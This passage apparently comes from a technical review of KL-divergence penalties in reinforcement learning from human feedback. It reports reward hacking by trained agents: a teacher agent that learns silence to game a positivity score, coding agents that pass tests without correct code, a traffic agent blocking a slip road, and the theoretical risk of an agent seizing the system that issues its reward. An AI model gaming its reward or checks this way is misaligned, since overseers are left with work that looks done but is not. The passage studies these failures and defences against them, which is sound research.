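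More human data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new. Cohen and colleagues point out that the simplest unprecedented event in a person's past month takes longer to describe than the simplest one in their second month of life. But they prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A designer who doubles the dataset therefore can't safely allow a noticeably larger KL budget.

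The theorem matters only if near-maximal proxy reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could permanently secure its reward by taking control of the system that issues it. Program lengths also make the limit looser than the 2030 example suggests. Even a very short search procedure, of 300 bits, would by itself add 208 nats to the limit. The theorem shows that the KL divergence needed for reward-seeking does not grow with the length of the episode and hardly grows with the amount of human data, but because the limit is so loose, it doesn't show that a 10-nat budget fails.

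Total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two policies' probabilities, could be a worse measure than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the reference policy copies human behaviour perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that the reference policy would never take.

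### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues then looked for similar behaviour in a real language model. They used the raw pretrained version of Mixtral-8x7B to write a conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent controlled the teacher, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score. Mixtral was also the reference policy. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

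The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as in ordinary RLHF. Once the agent found a strategy that earned enough reward, the penalty was too weak to matter, but a penalty strong enough to stop the strategy prevented the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a KL budget and that chose, at each token, what fraction of the remaining budget to use. They raised the budget gradually during training to a final value of 10 or 20 nats.

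With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a score of 0.5. This raised the total score because empty exchanges are short. If a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens and an empty one takes 8, an episode has room for 6 friendly exchanges, scoring at most 6 points, or 32 empty ones, scoring 16. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty exchanges. With 10 nats, it used almost all of its budget trying to force silence, with moderate success.

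Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. After several empty exchanges, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added very little KL. The researchers then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average KL per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should think about KL per episode rather than per token.

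For each pair of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose which was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The table shows how often it chose the agent with the larger budget, counting the untrained model as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the untrained model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against the untrained model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
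| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

Training therefore made the teacher worse, and a larger budget made it worse still, at least according to a language model.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent exploited the imitator's uncertainty rather than something in the human text. A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough to make certain a behaviour that would otherwise have about a 1 in 22,000 chance. They doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, so they conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the text. This is only an estimate, and a run of empty lines may be more common in Mixtral's training text than in real lessons, because Mixtral learned from web pages, which also contain blank templates and broken transcripts.

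They acknowledge that the experiment does not directly confirm the theorem, because both Mixtral and the training method are too weak. In the proof, the dangerous behaviour is simple because a short program can describe it as "maximise the reward". Silence is simple for another reason and happens to score well. The experiment does support the rest of the argument, that an imitator gives simple behaviours too much probability and that reinforcement learning finds them.

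The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one reward, one reference model and seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent learned to earn much less reward than the others. The reference policy was a raw pretrained model, whereas RLHF usually starts from one fine-tuned on good answers. A fine-tuned model would probably be silent much less often, so the KL penalty for silence might have been too large for the agent to adopt it, or the agent might have found another simple behaviour.

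### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a more pessimistic one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2022. The pessimistic imitator keeps all the reasonably plausible explanations of human behaviour, instead of averaging over explanations, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

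The slow lorry gives an invented example, with three equally plausible explanations of how people drive.

| | Wait | Outer lane | Hard shoulder | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Explanation B | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | – |
| Explanation C | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | – |
| Average (ordinary imitator) | 0.883 | 0.107 | 0.010 | – |
| Minimum (pessimistic imitator) | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |

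The ordinary imitator assigns the hard shoulder a probability of 1 per cent, which an agent can amplify. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero, because people may never use it, so any agent that used it would incur an infinite penalty. An agent that never asked for help would have a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.83), or 0.19 nats, for this decision alone.

If the plausible explanations of the demonstrators' behaviour include the true one, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators do. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrators, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The designers choose a threshold α, and an explanation counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every explanation with more weight. If the true explanation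 starts with weight w and α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ it remains plausible at every step.

The agent also asks for help less often over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of the help probabilities have a finite sum over all time. For example, a help probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition, and it would fall to one in a thousand by the millionth step.

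Nobody can yet build this imitator, because it would have to weigh every program that might describe people. An obvious substitute is an ensemble, which trains several neural networks separately on the same recordings and uses the lowest probability that any of them gives each action. But the guarantee holds only if at least one network is right about every action that matters. Networks with similar designs and data may all give the same bad action a small probability, and the minimum is then no safer than the average. Cohen and colleagues say ensembles may be an improvement but are reluctant to endorse them where a catastrophe is possible.

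In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) assume instead that if a mentor considers an action safe in one situation, it is probably also safe in similar ones. Their agent can ask the mentor what to do, and it tries to maximise the chance of getting through all its steps without an irreparable error. Under this assumption, the agent doesn't need a list of possible explanations of human behaviour, but its designers need a measure of similarity that they can trust.

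Asking for help also limits what an agent can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Someone might reasonably reward an agent for curing malaria even if its steps were unlike anything a person would try. Another commenter replied that judgements of reward can also fail in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues concede part of the objection, since they claim only a route to performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic.

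### Rewards with extreme values

In the teacher experiment, the bad behaviour had to become common before it raised the average reward much, because no reply could score above 1. If a proxy reward has no upper limit, even a rare behaviour can raise the average a lot. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a certain string of characters a score of 10,000, while ordinary answers score about 0. Raising the probability of that string from 0.000001 to 0.001 adds 0.006 nats to the KL divergence and 10 to the average reward, even if the other 999 answers in a thousand don't improve.

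*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that an agent can satisfy a KL penalty and still misbehave whenever the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly, as t grows, than any exponential function e^(−ct) with c > 0. For such a reward, some policy can achieve any chosen average reward with a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

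In the proof, the agent raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, which adds about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is then at most about (c/t) ln(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the reference policy's probability of getting a reward above t. For a heavy-tailed reward, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as the agent aims for higher rewards. In the table, c is 10 and an output with reward t has a reference probability of t^(−1.5).

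| Reward of the rare output | Reference probability | Agent's probability | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.37 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.006 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000001 | 0.00001 | 10 | 0.00008 nats |

If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, the reward would be light-tailed, and raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats. The formula for the optimal policy divides by a constant Z, the sum of π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all actions. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β, and no optimal policy exists because the agent can always do better by aiming for a more extreme reward.

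The effect on true quality depends on how true quality is distributed. Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, a policy can get a very high proxy reward while its true quality approaches the reference policy's. "Catastrophic" here means losing the whole benefit of training. The result would be worse if the rare outputs were also very harmful. If the string that scored 10,000 did 10,000 units of harm, true quality would fall by 10 on average, and the KL divergence would still be only 0.006 nats.

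Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality has no upper limit, and the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, lowering β makes the optimal policy's true quality rise without limit. But independence is a strong assumption. If scoring errors occur only on mediocre answers and vary more widely than true quality does, nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large errors, even though neither the errors nor true quality is heavy-tailed.

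The same contrast between heavy and light tails appears if designers drop the KL penalty and instead keep only the outputs that score above a high threshold. It also applies to KL penalties on the states an agent visits. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found that these penalties often could not separate real improvements from hacks in small test environments.

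To test whether real reward models give heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous. The result for Llama's texts matters more, since nobody uses random tokens as a reference policy.

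Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for sequences that the Starling reward model would overrate. The best one scored only 2.2, and its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). Writing it 1 per cent of the time would add less than 0.03 to the average reward and about 13 nats to the KL divergence. An agent could gain far more reward for the same divergence by choosing among ordinary good answers.

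This is good evidence that these two reward models would not fail in this way, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also point out that heavy-tailed policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training might never find them. Gao and colleagues measured a decline in true reward despite light tails, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality were not independent there. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

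Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. For the string whose probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.001, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 0.69, more than a hundred times the KL divergence. They prove that capping the Rényi divergence limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for tails as heavy as those in the table above. In their experiments, Rényi penalties of higher order kept the proxy reward closer to a trusted "gold" reward than a KL penalty did. Some of these tests used artificial heavy tails, so although they show that the remedy works, they don't show that designers commonly need it.

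Designers can avoid the problem altogether by setting limits on the reward. A check that gives 0 or 1 can't have a heavy tail, and neither can a capped score. But when the extreme values are real, capping removes the differences between them. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which would have no incentive to keep a huge loss from growing once its reward had reached the lower limit.

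### How averages hide a departure

Training software often reports the average KL divergence per step, but very different agents can have the same average. An agent that copies the reference policy for 999 steps of a 1,000-step episode, and on the other step takes an action the reference policy would take one time in a thousand, averages 0.007 nats per step.

| Behaviour over 1,000 steps | Average per step | Largest log-ratio at one step |
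|---|---|---|
| At every step, chooses one of two equally common options 56% of the time | 0.007 nats | 0.1 |
| Once per episode, always takes an action that the reference policy takes 1 time in 1,000 | 0.007 nats | 6.9 |
| In half of its episodes, takes an action that the reference policy takes 1 time in 4 million | 0.007 nats | 14.5 |

The first agent might have a slightly different tone, the second might disable a test in every episode, and the third might delete a database in every other episode. All three have a total KL of about 7 nats per episode, so switching from the average per step to the total wouldn't distinguish them. The last column distinguishes them because it shows ln(π/π_ref) for the single most unusual action.

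Averaging over episodes hides departures in the same way. The agent that reversed on one motorway journey in a thousand had an average KL divergence of only 0.006 nats per journey, but its log-ratio was 6.9 on each journey where it reversed.

A low KL divergence late in an episode can also be misleading, because the reference policy predicts each action from the episode so far, including the agent's own actions. The silent teacher's KL divergence per token fell because its earlier silence made further silence more likely under Mixtral, not because the agent had returned to normal.

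### What to log

Training software often computes a log-ratio for every token to apply the penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, so designers already have most of the numbers they need. They can add up the log-ratios for each episode and record each total, since the average may be low even when a few episodes are extreme. They need about 3,000 episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one instance of something that happens in one episode in a thousand.

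Testers should also record where in the episode the KL divergence arises. A few large values near the start, followed by a long run of small ones, are typical of an agent that has switched to another way of behaving. Someone should read those episodes from the beginning. Large values are not always bad, because the reference policy also assigns low probability to useful discoveries.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion suggested comparing the agent and the reference at several scales, for instance by looking at summaries of whole conversations as well as single tokens. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between summaries can't be larger than the divergence between the full texts, but summaries can make a departure easier to interpret. A reader can spot the odd behaviour more easily from the summary "The teacher never speaks" than from a list of log-ratios for newline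 tokens.

The log should include the rate of each rare behaviour that the designers listed when they audited the reference policy. Comparing these rates with the maximum that the KL budget allows shows how much further they could rise. The designers should count these behaviours as well as measure the KL divergence, because hacks that are already common among the reference policy's successes can spread with little increase in the divergence, as Li and colleagues' result on equal rewards implies.

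None of these records shows whether the agent is achieving the true objective. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves this for training with automatic checks. Suppose a coding agent's programs all pass their tests. In one case every program is correct, and in the other some fail on inputs that the tests omit. The rewards, probabilities and gradients are the same in both cases, so an alarm based on these quantities is no more likely to go off in the second case. No automatic correction based on them can guarantee to reduce the wrong programs without also reducing the correct ones. This includes a KL penalty, which uses only the policies and the reward.

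Judging some of the accepted answers for correctness supplies the missing information. The paper describes a training correction that uses these partial judgements. In experiments that included a language model, the correction reduced wrong answers and increased correct ones.

For tasks without a clear right answer, people can compare the agent's episodes with the reference policy's without knowing which is which. They should see a random sample as well as the episodes with the highest rewards and the largest log-ratios, because bad behaviour inherited from the reference policy won't stand out on either measure. Even a small sample can be enough when the failure is common. Cohen and colleagues could see what their teacher had learned by reading the first few transcripts.

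## Choosing a stronger constraint when the penalty fails

People who compare an agent's episodes with the reference policy's may find that the agent misbehaves despite its KL penalty. Its designers can raise the penalty's weight β, but this suppresses the improvements they want along with the misbehaviour. They can also use a different constraint that targets the specific way the KL penalty failed.

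### Sampling from the best of what people do

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a simple alternative in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market but whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q of the reference policy's behaviour. In the lorry example with q = 0.1, the top tenth is the outer lane and the hard shoulder, which people choose 9.9 and 0.1 per cent of the time. The quantilizer therefore takes the outer lane 99 per cent of the time and the hard shoulder 1 per cent.

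No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the reward overlooks, and suppose it is never negative. Then

Σ π_q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [π_ref(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) Σ π_ref(a) c(a),

so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. If cloned drivers cause an average of £2 of unmeasured damage per journey, a quantilizer that selects whole journeys with q = 0.01 causes at most £200. It reaches that figure only if all the damage happens in the hundredth of journeys with the highest reward.

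This quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. An agent limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 38 per cent, but the quantilizer can raise it only to 0.01 per cent. This limit holds however high the event's reward is, whereas a high enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty.

Taylor also proved that no other policy earns more proxy reward with the same guarantee. If designers don't know which actions are harmful, all the harm could lie in the action whose probability rose most. To guarantee that expected harm grows by at most a factor of 1/q, they therefore have to cap the increase in every action's probability at that factor. Under that cap, an agent earns the most proxy reward by applying the full increase to the actions with the highest reward.

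Best-of-n sampling offers a similar guarantee. The answer it selects is one of n drawn from the reference policy, so its harm can't exceed the combined harm of all n, which averages n times the reference policy's. Best-of-16 is therefore at most 16 times as harmful as the reference policy on average. It requires drawing and scoring 16 answers for each one used. This is practical for programs that designers can test in isolation, but not for driving, because a car can't try a journey 16 times before choosing one.

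The guarantee covers only a single choice. If an agent applies q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, a sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely, so the designers have to apply q to whole plans.

The guarantee is also weak when the reference policy does harm fairly often. The coding agent's reference policy solved the task honestly in 30 per cent of attempts and hacked it in another 10 per cent. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 passes every time, but a quarter of its passes are hacks, the same share as under a KL penalty.

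Quantilizers handle errors in the imitator better than a KL penalty does. If an imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of reward-seeking, Cohen and colleagues' agent could turn that into a certainty, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would raise it to at most one in 10,000. That may still be too high if the result could be a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues propose the pessimistic imitator for that case.

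### Penalising large increases in probability

Designers can also discourage large increases without setting a hard cap. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) [π(a)/π_ref(a)] − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, and chi-squared averages the ratio itself. If an agent makes an action 1,000 times as likely, each use adds 6.9 to the KL average but 1,000 to the chi-squared average. Under a chi-squared budget of 1, an agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 0.1 per cent and that of a one-in-a-billion event to 0.003 per cent. Under a KL budget of 1 nat, it can raise them to 9.5 and 5.9 per cent.

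The best policy under a chi-squared penalty is

π∗(a) = π_ref(a) × max( 0, (r(a) − Λ)/(2β) ),

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action's probability therefore grows in proportion to its reward above Λ, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The table compares three drivers behind the slow lorry, with β and q chosen so that all three earn the same average reward, 1.101.

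| Manoeuvre | Reference | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty | Quantilizer (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the lorry | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Overtake in the outer lane | 0.099 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Pass on the hard shoulder | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The chi-squared penalty and the quantilizer keep use of the hard shoulder rare, but they almost eliminate waiting, which people do most of the time. They suit designers who worry more about rare, harmful actions than about preserving common habits. When actions have equal rewards, all three methods keep them in the same proportions to one another as in the reference policy.

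### What chi-squared penalties guarantee

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a further reason to penalise the ratio. A reward model learns from comparisons of the reference policy's answers, so its errors are small on average over those answers but may be large on rare ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the agent's answers is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's, where χ² is the agent's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and the divergence is 3, the average error is at most 0.2. A small KL divergence gives no such limit, because an agent can raise the probability of a rare, badly misjudged answer a thousandfold and add only 0.006 nats to the divergence.

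The χPO method changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. This amounts to combining a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to D, the optimal policy makes no answer more than about 1 + D/β times as likely as it is under the reference model. With a KL penalty alone, the limit is exp(D/β). For D = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

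The main theorem bounds how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below that of any rival policy. If β is set appropriately for that rival, the shortfall is at most a constant times √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is 1 plus the rival's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. A rival that picks from the better half of the reference policy's answers has C = 2. One that always gives an answer with a reference probability of one in a thousand has C = 1,000, so the same guarantee takes 500 times as many comparisons. Guarantees for DPO depend on the policy that the data cover worst, even when a good policy is well covered.

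Huang and colleagues also show that continuing to train the model to imitate the reference policy's answers during DPO does not generally give the same protection. That extra training is equivalent to adding a reference-first KL penalty.

The theorem assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes human preferences and that the network can represent the optimal policy. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, by a factor of 22,000 for a range of 5, so designers can't use the theorem to decide how many comparisons to collect. The best β also depends on quantities they don't know. The theorem is a good reason to try a chi-squared penalty when a reward model becomes unreliable away from its data, but it doesn't show how much the penalty will help.

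### Penalising the situations an agent reaches

Stronger penalties on actions can still allow small changes that add up. Suppose a cloned driver drifts 1 centimetre left or right with equal probability at each step, while the agent drifts left 60 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the clone is usually within about 60 centimetres of its original line, while the agent is about 2 metres to the left.

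Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found this pattern in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward prioritized lowering the cost of insulin. The agent chose slightly lower doses than its reference policy, and the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

One proposal is to penalise the difference between the agent's occupancy measure and the clone's. An occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over an episode. For the drifting car, it would include how often the car was in each position on the road. Capping the total KL divergence of actions also limits how far the car's position can differ from the clone's, but over a long episode the total may be too large to give a useful limit.

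Laidlaw and colleagues begin by defining reward hacking. Designers usually choose a proxy reward because it correlates with what they want in familiar conditions, so the definition covers only proxies that correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

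A traffic simulation illustrates the definition. A few autonomous cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the designers want to reduce everyone's journey time. Average speed is a reasonable proxy, because journeys normally take less time when traffic moves faster. But an agent that optimises average speed blocks the slip road, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the slip road stand still.

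The definition usefully rules out rewards that were never sensible proxies, but it overlooks some hacks. At β = 0.2, the coding agent's honest passes rose from 30 to 74 per cent of attempts and its hacks from 10 to 25 per cent. If only honest passes count towards true reward, that reward more than doubled, so the agent was not reward hacking under this definition.

The definition leads to a guarantee in three steps. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and call their correlation ρ. The proxy reward then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error, where the error is uncorrelated with the true reward and averages zero under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the agent's average error is at most √χ², where χ² compares the two occupancy measures. Rearranging gives

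true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ] / ρ.

Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, it may have fallen by as much as 0.375. Designers can't calculate ρ from the proxy alone, so they need people to judge the true reward in a sample of the reference policy's episodes.

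No formula gives the occupancy measure of a large network directly. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates how much more often the agent visits each state and action than the reference policy does, and the agent loses reward for visiting those that are rare under the reference policy. The discriminator and the agent take turns training, which adds computation and a new source of error.

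The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. In the tomato gridworld, a robot earns true reward for watering tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
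|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

In glucose control, almost all the improvement came from comparing states as well as actions, and switching from KL to chi-squared made little difference. In the tomato gridworld, most of the improvement came from making both changes together. RLHF has no separate occupancy result because a chatbot's whole answer counts as one action, which makes penalties on actions and on occupancy equivalent. The two would differ for an agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation. In RLHF, chi-squared's small advantage over KL is within the variation between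 runs, though chi-squared's results varied less.

These figures make every penalty look better than it would in practice, because the researchers tried several weights and reported the one with the highest true reward, which designers can't do if they can't measure true reward. In the pandemic simulation, where the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy omits their political cost, even the best weight achieved less than half of the possible improvement. An agent trained on the true reward scored −2.65.

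### When no weight separates improvement from hacking

A penalty can work only if some weight makes the intended policy score better than both the reference policy and the hack. Call their proxy rewards J_intended, J_ref and J_hack, and call the distances of the intended policy and the hack from the reference policy D_intended and D_hack. If the hack earns more and lies further away, the weight must satisfy

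(J_hack − J_intended) / (D_hack − D_intended) < β < (J_intended − J_ref) / D_intended.

If the hack earns more and is no further away than the intended policy, no weight works at all.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* tested this condition in four gridworlds with ten sets of agents. In each set, one agent learned in a safe version of the environment and served as the reference policy, another learned to hack, and a third trained on the true reward. The researchers measured differences in occupancy with two divergences, KL and the square root of chi-squared, and turned each agent's learned values into a policy in two ways. A suitable weight existed in about a quarter of all cases.

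No KL penalty weight works in a game called Rocks and Diamonds. Diamonds earn 1 point per step and rocks lose 1, but the agent can flip a switch that makes the observed reward for rocks 10. This hack earns so much proxy reward that any weight large enough to prevent it also makes the intended policy score worse than the reference policy.

This evidence is weaker than a training experiment because the researchers only scored three ready-made policies. An agent trained under the penalty might have found a fourth that improved on the reference policy without hacking. Their tomato gridworld had a suitable weight in at most 30 per cent of sets. But in the similar gridworld from *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent that did slightly better than one trained on the true reward (9.17 against 8.54). The two results are compatible because the reference policies differed. They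 suggest that designers should test whether a workable weight exists before relying on a penalty.

### What distance from people can't reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, an analysis from September 2026, describes a limit that remains even if a workable weight exists. If the KL divergence is K nats, the hacking rate can differ from the reference policy's by at most √(K/2). To guarantee that the coding agent's hacking rate, which starts at 10 per cent, stays below 15 per cent, K must be below 0.005 nats. But the same inequality applies to honest passes, which could then rise only from 30 to 35 per cent. At 2 nats, the permitted difference is 100 percentage points, so the inequality no longer limits either rate.

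The bound limits movement toward correct answers as well as toward hacks, and a penalty can't distinguish between the two. Suppose two tasks have the same tests and the same reference policy, but every correct answer in one is a hack in the other. Training makes the same updates in both, so an update that reduces hacks in one task reduces correct answers in the other.

This argument also applies to chi-squared penalties, occupancy penalties and quantilizers, because none of them uses information about which accepted answers are correct. They can still work on a particular task if the designers have independent evidence that the reference policy rarely hacks. Without such evidence, a penalty may do harm by pulling an agent that has learned to prefer correct answers back towards a reference policy that hacks more.

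### Changing the reference policy or the reward

Designers can respond by cloning a better reference policy, adding terms to the reward or correcting mistakes in the reward. The first two can make a workable penalty weight possible, as an invented example shows. Suppose the reference policy earns a proxy reward of 10, the intended policy earns 14 and the hack earns 30. Suppose also that the intended policy is at distance 2 from the reference policy and the hack is at distance 3.

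| Change | Weight must be above | Weight must be below | Workable weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 | None |
| A better reference policy earns 12 and is 0.1 from the intended policy | 5.5 | 20 | 5.5 to 20 |
| A new reward term deducts 15 for the hack | 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |

A better reference policy requires demonstrations close to the intended behaviour, which may not exist for tasks that people do badly. Replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the agent also brings the reference closer to that behaviour, but the new reference includes any hacks the agent has learned. A new reward term doesn't need better demonstrations, but it works only for hacks that the designers know about and can detect.

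*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* proposes checking the experiences an agent learns from instead of limiting how far its policy moves from human behaviour. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without. It then estimates how well each copy would do, using a reward model and value estimates the agent had already learned. The agent discards the experience if training on it leads to a worse policy by those estimates.

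In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this method performed about as well as training on the true reward. It needs initial data without hacks, and on the robot tasks training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. The method also fails if the learned reward model already rewards the hack. An agent trained with the reward model frozen after its initial training matched the true-reward agent in five of the seven tasks, so much of the benefit may come from the hack-free initial data. The experiments did not include language models.

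When hacks and correct answers earn the same reward, designers can use the correction in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. A person or a better test audits some of the accepted answers, and training lowers the probability of the hacks found this way, with an adjustment that keeps the pass rate growing as before. If the tests accept every correct answer, each accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so the probability taken from hacks goes to correct answers.

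The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary GRPO training, the model passed the check 99.4 per cent of the time but was correct only 2.2 per cent of the time. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2 per cent, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2 per cent.

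This is strong evidence that a modest number of audits can correct a common, repeated hack. However, the researchers planted the hack, and the audits contained no errors. Rare or varied hacks would take more audits to find, and judging a large program is harder than checking a row of digits.

### Matching the constraint to the failure

The signs of failure can help designers decide what to change.

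| What the designers observe | What to try | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A few episodes cause serious harm and have very large log-ratios | A quantilizer or best-of-n | Harm that is rare under the reference policy, and a way to score whole episodes in advance |
| People's ratings fall while the reward model's scores rise | A chi-squared penalty | Comparisons of the reference policy's own answers |
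| Each action looks ordinary, but the agent reaches situations that people rarely do | An occupancy penalty | A simulator or many safe episodes, and a reliable discriminator |
| Every weight that stops the hack also stops the improvement | A better reference policy or new reward terms | Better demonstrations, or a way to detect the hack |
| Hacks make up the same share of successes at every weight | Audits that correct the reward | People or tests that can judge some accepted answers |

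Auditing the reference policy before training can reveal the last of these problems. If many of its successes are hacks, correcting the reward or cleaning the demonstrations should come first, because a stronger constraint would preserve the hacks.
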